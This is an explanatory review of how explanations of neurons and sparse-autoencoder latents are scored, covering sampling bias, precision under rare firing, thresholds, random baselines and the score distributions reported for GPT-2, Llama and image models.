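Simulation has traditionally used "top-and-random" sampling, which combines the passages where the unit fires most strongly with random text. The unit doesn't fire on nearly all random text, so the test mainly shows whether the explanation distinguishes the strongest activations from zero. The test leaves out weak and medium activations, as well as passages that resemble the activating ones but don't make the unit fire.

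EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, since it also covers "bus stop". But in a top-and-random test, all of the strongest passages contain "stop" and probably none of the random ones do, so the broad explanation would score about as well as the correct one. An explanation that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow, but it would also score well if all of the strongest passages contained "don't".

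To catch explanations that are too narrow, Paulo and colleagues divide a latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. They test the explanation on ten passages from each group and 100 passages that don't activate the latent. Sensitivity is the share of activating passages that the scorer correctly identifies from the explanation, and specificity is the share of non-activating passages that it correctly rejects.

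Explanations written from the strongest examples had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than explanations written from all ten activation deciles, and their sensitivity fell faster as activations got weaker. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for the first group and 0.77 for the second. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown the difference.

The gap can be much larger for a single latent. One latent appeared to stand for buffers (things that separate or protect) when judged by its strongest activations. Examples from the full range of activations showed that it also fires on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. An explanation that included these uses raised the latent's detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food, but an explainer given the full range wrote a vague explanation about prepositions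 and articles. That explanation scored 0.54 on detection, against 0.89 for the one about food. Testing both explanations on the full range shows which is more accurate.

A latent's weak activations can differ from its strong ones even when its main meaning is clear. Paulo and Belrose changed the intruder test so that all five passages activated the same latent, but the intruder came from a different decile. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the intruder could be found only by chance, one time in five. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. In the ordinary intruder test, human accuracy was 78% on the highest deciles and 64% overall.

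The silent passages should be chosen as carefully as the activating ones. Random text is usually too easy to reject, because it seldom contains the word or subject that the explanation mentions. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate latents with similar directions but not the latent under test. The test then checks whether an explanation distinguishes "stop" after "won't" from "stop" in general. They cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to tell similar latents apart.

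### Why rare units make good scores misleading

An explanation with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets 90% of the answers right on a test with equal numbers of activating and silent passages. But the latent may realistically fire on only one text in 10,000, since Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE latent.

In a million texts, such a latent is active on 100, and the explanation correctly picks out 90 of them. It also wrongly picks out 10% of the 999,900 texts where the latent is inactive, which is 99,990. Of the 100,080 texts it picks out, the latent is active on only 90, or about 0.09%.

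This share is called the precision. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the fraction of texts on which the latent fires, it is

precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

With the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, the precision depends on how often the latent fires:

| Latent fires on | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 text in 2 | 90% |
| 1 text in 10 | 50% |
| 1 text in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 text in 1,000 | 0.9% |
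| 1 text in 10,000 | 0.09% |

For the rarest latent in the table, specificity must reach about 99.991% for half the positive predictions to be right. A test with 100 silent passages is far too small to establish that. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, the 95% Wilson interval allows a false positive rate of up to 3.7%, which would put precision at about 0.2%. The scorer would have to reject roughly 43,000 silent passages without a mistake to show that the rate is low enough.

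The scorer may cause some of the false positives. A poor scorer could accept 10% of random passages even if the explanation clearly rules them out. That error rate may not matter much to someone who wants a readable label for a latent, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict the latent's activations from the explanation, because nearly all the predicted firings would be false.

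### Scores that work for rare units

A sound score should fall when an explanation is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which scores do so in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They used units whose concept was known, with labels marking the inputs that contain it. They imitated a narrow explanation by removing half of the labels at random, and a broad one by labeling random other inputs until there were twice as many labels as originally.

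| Score | Units whose score fell when the explanation was too narrow | Units whose score fell when it was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Sensitivity alone | 99% | 0% |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and is high only if both are. Of the 18 scores tested, only five passed: F1, correlation over all inputs, cosine similarity, and two others that also account for precision. Most failures came from units that rarely fire. When units fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score except sensitivity detected an explanation that was too broad.

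When a latent rarely fires, balanced accuracy can stay close to 1 even if many of an explanation's positive predictions are wrong. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 10,000, and an explanation predicts that it fires on all of those texts and on an equal number of others. Half of the positive predictions are wrong, but specificity is still 99.99%, and balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99995. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

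The common tests for latents have the same weakness. Detection and fuzzing use the share of correct answers on equal numbers of activating and silent passages, which is the same as balanced accuracy. Embedding and surprisal scoring use AUROC, which also failed. Switching to F1 does not help if half the passages are still activating. The explanation with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of 0.90 on such a test and about 0.002 on ordinary text. The test has to use representative text or correct for how the passages were chosen.

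*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes that correction affordable. It estimates the correlation between neurons in image models and their explanations over a dataset of 50,000 images. Paying people to label every image for one explanation would cost about $600. Instead, a cheap model guesses which images contain the concept, and people mostly label the images likely to affect the correlation. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as it would have been at random counts for a twentieth as much in the result. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, and the method needs about 13 times fewer images.

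Mistakes by human raters create the same base-rate problem as a careless scorer. The team estimated that raters gave the wrong answer 23% of the time. For a concept present in 1% of images, that error rate would produce about 30 false positives for every true positive. The team combined several ratings with a prior estimate of the probability that the concept was present, which cut the number of ratings needed by about a factor of three. Together, the two methods reduced the cost by a factor of about 40, and the team evaluated 1,000 explanations for $2,160.

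The best explanation method in *Beyond Top Activations* reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activations. It was the only method designed to fit the full range of activations. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced explanations that were too specific. The study covered neurons in image models, so explanations of SAE latents in language models may do better, but top-and-random scores can't show whether they do.

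### When the latent misses examples of its own concept

An explanation can also fail because the latent is unreliable. A latent may fire only on mentions of watermelon but miss many of them. Every passage that activates it then fits the explanation "watermelon", and randomly chosen passages where it does not fire rarely mention the fruit, so the explanation scores high on the usual tests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such latents directly. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and measured the share that activated the latent, which they call the latent's sensitivity. They left out an explanation of the latent because in early trials adding one made the new texts less likely to activate it. A latent's sensitivity differs from an explanation's sensitivity, which is the share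 of activating passages that the explanation correctly identifies. If a latent has low sensitivity, even an accurate description of its examples will produce many false positives.

In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most five of their ten new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most two. A latent that responds to 70% of such texts would have a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may respond to more such texts than these counts suggest. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

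The new texts themselves do not seem to be the cause of the failures. People who did not know where each text came from compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because they left out those with too few examples and those that often stopped firing when their passages were shortened. The 6% therefore describes the latents that were easiest to test, and the rate among the others is unknown. Across seven types of SAE, larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. Larger SAEs also tend to get better explanation scores, so comparing SAEs on those scores alone can favour one whose latents miss more examples of the concepts they are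 supposed to represent.

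## Deciding what score counts as explained

A coverage figure needs a cutoff between explained and unexplained units, and researchers often choose a round number. OpenAI used a cutoff of 0.8 for GPT-2 neurons, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted latents above 0.7. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate latents on a scale up to 14 and regarded those above 8 as quite interpretable, though they called this judgement very subjective. A round number is easier to defend if researchers know how often useless explanations pass it and how often good ones fail.

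### How often guessing passes

On a detection test with equal numbers of activating and silent passages, a useless explanation should score about 0.5, but on a short test it can score well above that by luck. The table gives the probability that a scorer who guesses every answer reaches 0.7.

| Passages in the test | Correct answers needed | Probability of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 9.0% |
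| 20 | 14 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.004% |

If an SAE had 73,728 latents and every explanation were useless, about 6,600 latents would pass the 14-passage test by chance, and about three would pass the 100-passage test. A scorer that always answers "no" can pass every latent on an unbalanced test.

Longer tests remove the lucky passes, but they can also detect very small differences from guessing. With 10,000 passages, a score of 0.51 is significantly better than chance at the 5% level, although the scorer still gets almost half the answers wrong. Beating chance therefore shows that an explanation carries some information about the unit, which is much less than most people would mean by "explained".

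### Sixty-one latents or seventeen

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives results for both kinds of line. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Its SAE has 2,048 latents. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 that fire fairly rarely, then removed those that fired too densely or in too few proteins, leaving 141.

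Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose designed, with stretches of protein instead of text. Each latent had between 24 and 54 trials, and a random guess had a 20% chance of being right in each.

Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as interpretable if Claude found the intruder in at least half of its trials. Seventeen of the 141 latents passed (12.1%). Their code also records which latents beat chance at the 5% level in the same trials, and 61 did (43%), which is 3.6 times as many.

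A latent with 42 trials, the median number, needs 14 correct answers to pass the weaker test and 21 to pass the stricter one. If none of the 141 latents had any pattern, about seven at most would pass the weaker test on average, so luck can explain only a few of the 61 passes. Most of the 44 latents that passed only the weaker test probably have a pattern that Claude sometimes recognises, but on these latents it missed the intruder more often than it found it.

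The argument for 0.5 is that guessing would reach it less than once in 1,000 attempts, even with only 24 trials. That rules out luck but doesn't justify 0.5 over a lower bar, since with 42 trials guessing would reach 0.4 only about once in 500 attempts. Jedryszek and Crook say they fixed the bar in advance as a round number and did not tune it, which at least prevented them from choosing the bar that gave the best result.

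The cutoff also excluded a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. Its intruder score was 0.42, yet it fires far more often on amino acids that a public database of protein annotations lists as binding zinc than on other amino acids of the same types.

Individual scores are also uncertain. A latent with 21 correct answers out of 42 has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.64, so latents near the threshold could easily land on the other side of it in a second run. All 5,640 trials cost $28.76, so running more trials on the borderline latents would be cheap.

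A low score can also be caused by the judge. Positive controls, which are units with a known meaning, show whether a good unit can pass the test at all. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's replies to 16 tokens, it got 17% right on 20 amino-acid controls. With 512 tokens, it got 97% right. Without these controls, they might have concluded that the SAE had almost no interpretable latents.

A latent may pass only because it fires on a particular amino acid. Claude relied heavily on this cue. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, against 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 passing latents also passed under the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other stretches, Claude found the intruder 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Firing on one amino acid is a real property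 of a latent, but readers might take "interpretable" to mean something more, such as recognising a binding site.

The 12.1% comes from a sample that covers only a band of less frequent latents, so it is not an estimate for the whole SAE. Jedryszek and Crook chose that band after an earlier comparison of mostly frequent latents found nothing.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

A random baseline sets a higher standard than guessing, because an explainer may find a describable pattern even in a unit that training did not shape. The useful comparison is with how often such units pass the same test.

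Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also includes a separate experiment on synthetic data. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents in four versions, three of which kept some parts at or near their random starting values. The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, an average of 160 per token here.

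| Version | What stays random | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Latent directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values | 0.785 |
| Frozen decoder | Latent directions | 0.570 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to | 0.475 |

They scored 200 random latents from each version, leaving out any that fired on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its strongest passages. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then did a detection test on 100 new passages. Of these, 50 activated the latent at various strengths and 50 were random passages that didn't activate it.

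The mean score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). In the frozen-encoder version, whose encoder weights are random, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Guessing would almost never reach that score on a test of 100 passages, so a threshold of 0.7 would exclude almost all lucky guesses but still count those latents as explained.

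The closeness of 0.90 and 0.88 is weaker evidence, because the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Its new direction can be

0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. The latents therefore can't match most features closely, but they can still move a long way towards them.

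The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also free to learn. Explanation scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder restricts the encoder only indirectly, so the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for these scores.

The random silent passages may also make the test so easy that it fails to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. The explanation scores come from a single training run of each version. If scores within a version have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the true gap between the two means could be anywhere from zero to 0.04.

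Korznikov and colleagues overstate many of their comparisons when they say their baselines also match trained SAEs on several other measures. They tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds each. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at identifying a concept from a single latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Still, some of the gaps are small given that the baselines are partly random SAEs.

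The frozen-encoder result has a different limitation. Its latents respond to random directions in a trained model's activations, and some of those directions may pick up structure that the model learned. A 30% pass rate makes a score above 0.7 poor evidence that the SAE's training found something special, but it doesn't mean that the explanations that passed are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data and settings as any new SAE, running the same tests on each, and comparing the results on each measure separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 GPU, so training the baselines is practical at this size.

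They also recommend using several seeds where feasible, and an independent audit supports that advice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench and found that two were too unreliable to use at their standard settings. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. A small lead over a baseline may therefore disappear when someone repeats the test.

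### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, whereas tests with frozen SAEs leave the language model intact. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. In a third, they used the models as they were before any training.

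One study used fuzzing to score 100 latents per SAE, for trained and random versions of models of different sizes, and reported the AUROC. The trained and random results largely overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the study gave the trained model a new random vector for a token each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but not on the model having learned anything.

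A random network processes a given token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find latents for individual tokens. In the random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents fired on "Fest", on "trainers", and on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Such latents can be easy to explain, but they reflect the text more than the model's computation.

Heap and colleagues could see the difference between the models by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

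H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Latents in the random models generally had low entropy, and those with higher entropy tended to score worse. Only the trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores.

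With a cutoff based on the score alone, a latent for "Fest" and a latent for an abstract idea count as equally explained if both pass. A coverage study could separate them by reporting the pass rate at several levels of entropy. Entropy is only a rough guide, because a latent can fire on many unrelated tokens without representing anything abstract.

In an earlier control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than token statistics alone would produce. Both studies found that SAEs learn single-token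 latents from random models, and Heap and colleagues add that an average score can miss what a trained model has beyond these latents.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the results valid but thought that the pipeline for writing and scoring explanations was partly responsible for them. A harder test might separate trained from random models more clearly. A baseline pass rate therefore applies only to the pipeline that produced it, and a study with a different explainer, scorer or choice of passages needs its own baseline. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

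### Correcting for a baseline

Once researchers have a baseline, they can correct a pass rate for it. Let S be the share of units above the line and B the share of baseline units above the same line. Suppose that a fraction e of the units have genuinely good explanations and all of these pass, while the remaining units pass as often as baseline units do. Then

S = e + (1 − e)B

and solving for e gives

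e = (S − B) / (1 − B)

| Share of units that pass | Corrected, if 10% of baseline units pass | If 30% pass | If 60% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 29% | below zero |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 75% |

A result below zero means the baseline did better than the units under study, so the test offers no evidence that any of them are explained.

The formula needs the share of units above the threshold, which a mean indicates only roughly. The trained SAE of Korznikov and colleagues has a mean score of 0.90. Since no score can exceed 1, at least two thirds of its latents must score above 0.7. With the frozen-encoder baseline of 30%, the corrected share is therefore between 52% and 100%. With the soft-frozen SAE as the baseline, we can't tell from the two means whether the corrected share is above zero.

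Each assumption can fail. If good units pass at a rate t below 100%, the denominator becomes t − B. With S at 80%, B at 30% and t at 90%, the corrected share is 83% instead of 71%. Positive controls like those for Boltz-1 can provide an estimate of t. The unexplained units may also pass more or less often than baseline units, for example because they fire at different rates, so the baseline units should have firing rates similar to those of the units under study.

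Some baseline units may also have accurate explanations. For example, if a latent in a random model fires only on "Fest", then "fires only on 'Fest'" is a correct explanation of it. Subtracting such latents makes sense for a claim about what the model learned, but it would understate how many units have accurate explanations.

Sampling error affects both shares. If 80% of 200 units pass and 30% of 200 baseline units pass, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 63% to 80%.

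Researchers can also use the baseline to set the threshold, for example at the score that only 5% of baseline units exceed. The correction then matters little, since it lowers a pass rate of 60% only to 58%. For the frozen-encoder SAE, the threshold would be well above 0.7, because 30% of its latents exceed 0.7. With 200 baseline latents, only ten would score above the threshold, so its exact position would be uncertain.

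### Whether the highest scores hold up

Raising the threshold helps only if units with higher scores have better explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this at the top of the range, on 300 neurons sampled from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations, by the paper's count, scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's study. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

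The explanations had a mean F1 of 0.56, with a precision of 64% and a sensitivity of 50%. When the researchers paired them with random neurons, the mean F1 was zero. The explanations were therefore much better than random pairings, but far from complete. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not fire on "Thursday" and did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Explanations with these errors can still score above 0.8 because OpenAI's test used top-and-random sampling, with only five passages of each kind per neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of the years it names. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The mistake would almost never affect the score, which could even be perfect.

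The F1 values had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores. With 300 neurons, this is not clearly different from zero, and any correlation is harder to detect when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1. Still, the study found no sign that a cutoff of 0.9 would have selected better explanations than a cutoff of 0.8. The study's test was also stricter in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's explanations mainly described strong activations.

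The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations suggested. For instance, they took a neuron's activation while the model read "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model read "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons in each layer, starting with those whose explanations for the concept had the highest scores.

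On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, though they did somewhat better on a task about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. High explanation scores were therefore a poor way to find the neurons that mattered. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, so the lack of an effect from one neuron would not show that its explanation is false.

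More recent results are better, though none repeats the same test. The 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues is direct evidence that newer neuron descriptions capture something the model uses. Tian and colleagues found few unreliable latents among the highest-scoring ones.

Jedryszek and Crook also compared descriptions of the 17 passing Boltz-1 latents with annotations of the proteins. Claude had written the descriptions in a separate step. All 17 were right about the amino acids. Sixteen also made a testable claim about context, such as binding zinc, and 11 of those claims were correct. One latent fires on the amino acid histidine within a short sequence called the HRD motif. In proteins that contain the motif, it fired on no other histidine, but it fired in only nine of the 23 motifs in the data. If "explained" means that the description must also be right about context, only 11 of the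 17 latents qualify, or about 8% of the 141.

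## How neuron scores are distributed

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Just over 1,000 of these neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI wrote that the vast majority scored poorly. A cutoff of 0.8 counts almost every neuron as unexplained, but it doesn't distinguish neurons that scored 0.7 from those that scored 0.

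### Most GPT-2 neurons scored close to zero

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean score of 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. These scores are correlations, so squaring one gives the share of a neuron's variance that the predictions can account for. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.151 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

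Other work on the same neurons gives figures for the upper tail. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary of the OpenAI paper, reports that a score of 0.718 is higher than those of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons have scores from 0.83 to 0.98.

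| Point in the GPT-2 XL distribution | Score |
|---|---|
| Commonest scores in most layers | near 0 |
| Mean | 0.151 |
| Exceeded by about 1.5% of neurons | 0.718 |
| 1,000th highest | 0.83 |
| Highest | 0.98 |

If the 1,000th neuron scored 0.83, more than 1,000 neurons must have reached 0.8, which agrees with OpenAI's count.

The table doesn't give the median, but it is probably below the mean, because the scores pile up near zero and have a long upper tail. If no score were negative, the median could be at most twice the mean, or 0.30, because no more than half of the neurons could score that high. A few negative scores would raise that limit slightly. When people rated neurons in a different model, the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

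Scores also fell with depth. Most of the top 1,000 neurons were in the first few layers, so a sample from those layers would make the whole model look better explained than it is. Atkinson and Feucht add that scores dropped sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested that this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

These figures are for top-and-random passages, and scores on random text alone were lower. A random sample contains few activations of a neuron that seldom fires, so a low random-only score can result from too few examples as well as from a poor explanation.

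### Whether the neurons or the explanations are at fault

A low score could mean that a neuron has no simple pattern or that GPT-4 failed to describe it. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that the human explanations also scored low.

In another experiment in the OpenAI study, Bills and colleagues used the same explainer and scorer on directions in layer 10 that combine many neurons, instead of on single neurons. They started with a random direction, explained it, adjusted it to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could therefore write high-scoring explanations when something was easy to describe, which suggests that many of the neurons themselves are hard to describe briefly.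 However, the comparison is biased towards the directions because the procedure optimised them for the score.

Lee and colleagues rescored some of the neurons using GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the model that predicts activations from an explanation. GPT-4 wrote new explanations using OpenAI's original prompt, and their scores averaged 0.121 across 480 randomly chosen neurons. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.1, nearly as large as the mean.

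They also rescored 480 neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. These averaged 0.228, a drop of at least 35%, while the average for random neurons was about 20% below OpenAI's. The weaker simulator probably explains part of both drops. We would expect the larger drop among the selected neurons if some of them had passed 0.35 partly by luck. A coverage figure based on one round of scoring includes such neurons.

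Human raters scored the explanations much higher than the simulator-based method did. Five of the researchers rated explanations of neurons that scored above 0.35, after looking at each neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. An explanation can look right to someone who compares it with examples and still be a poor guide to the activation on each token.

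### What the low scores still contain

Most of the explanations may still be informative even though the mean score is near 0.15. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and scored GPT-4's existing explanations with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The mean score was 0.197, and it fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons.

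The real explanation beat the shuffled one for 334 of the 400 neurons, or 83.5%. A useless explanation should win about half the time. If every informative explanation wins, the baseline correction used for pass rates gives

(0.835 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 67%

Roughly two thirds of the neurons (between about 59% and 74%, allowing for sampling error) had an explanation that gave at least some information about when they fire, but fewer than one in 100 had an explanation that scored 0.8.

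A neuron score may reflect only a little information about the neuron. OpenAI's data files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts that the neuron is active on every token of those five passages and inactive elsewhere. The rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 on the same neurons, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it did not use this shortcut. Still, a method that could identify the strongest passages, but not which tokens mattered, would have outscored GPT-4 on average.

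Chen splits the score r into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that gives every token its passage's true average scores exactly η, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. Squaring that gives about 8%, so a typical neuron's activation varies mostly from token to token within a passage. GPT-4 predicted this variation weakly, with an average r_w of 0.143.

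The mean score also depends on the simulator. For the same explanations and passages, it was 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev, though the gap between the first two could be due to chance. Jev's mean was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, with 0.027 of the difference coming from telling passages apart and 0.010 from picking out tokens within them.

### Llama's neurons peak near 0.5

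Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Each neuron got two descriptions because its activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The most common scores in each layer were close to or above 0.5, whereas GPT-2's scores were mostly close to 0.

The scores had two peaks in layers 14 to 18, 30 and 31. Those seven layers contain about 100,000 neurons, or 22% of the total. In such a layer, the mean score may lie between the peaks, where there are few neurons.

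The average score also changed with depth differently than in GPT-2, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising. Two other explainer models produced a similar curve on a sample of 2,000 neurons, so the shape does not depend on which of the three wrote the descriptions.

### Why 0.61 and 0.15 are not comparable

The most often quoted figure from this work is an average score of 0.61 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.55 for a human expert. It comes from 100 random neurons, each scored on either its positive or its negative side. The automated average is about four times GPT-2's 0.151, but that ratio doesn't measure how much explanations improved, because much more than the explanations had changed.

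| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.151 | 0.61 |
| Neurons behind the mean | All 307,200 | 100 |
| Simulator | GPT-4, following a prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task |
| Test passages per neuron | 5 strongest, 5 random | 20 strongest, 5 random |

The choice of simulator makes the largest measured difference to the scores. Choi and colleagues trained theirs on descriptions from a similar explainer, and warn that it could learn links between wording and activations that a person would not see. When they rescored the same 100 neurons with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for automated descriptions and from 0.55 to 0.34 for human ones. Changing the simulator alone removes half the apparent gap between 0.61 and 0.151.

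The test passages differ in source as well as number. Half came from chats with language models and half from web pages, and all opened with the same 30-token chat header. In a 95-token passage, the header made up almost a third of the text. A trained simulator may learn to predict activations on this fixed header without using the description, which would raise the score.

The third difference is that Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each side of a neuron and kept the one that scored best. For one neuron in layer 31, they show five sampled descriptions, which scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one says that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". With a single attempt, this neuron would probably have counted as unexplained. But choosing the best of 25 also favours descriptions that happen to suit the passages used to choose them.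 Scores were 0.04 lower on average on new passages, so this overfitting was small.

Selection also complicates the comparison with the human expert, who wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. Human and automated scores were correlated across neurons, so the same neurons tended to be hard for both to describe. As with GPT-2, low scores seem to be due to the neurons as well as to whoever describes them.

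Even without the trained simulator, the score of 0.38 is well above 0.151. Better explanations probably account for some of that difference, but the model, the passages and the selection also changed, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### Vision models differ mostly in their worst units

The largest published set of unit scores comes from *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. A unit here is a neuron or a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image. The paper left out each model's first and last layers, as well as any units whose activation never changed.

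Their test does not involve a written explanation. It starts from a task for people, who see images that activate a unit strongly (E⁺) and images that activate it weakly (E⁻). They then have to say which of two new images, q⁺ or q⁻, belongs with the strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the person with a program that measures how similar two images look. With s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image and a set, the probability of a correct choice is

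p = σ(α{[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

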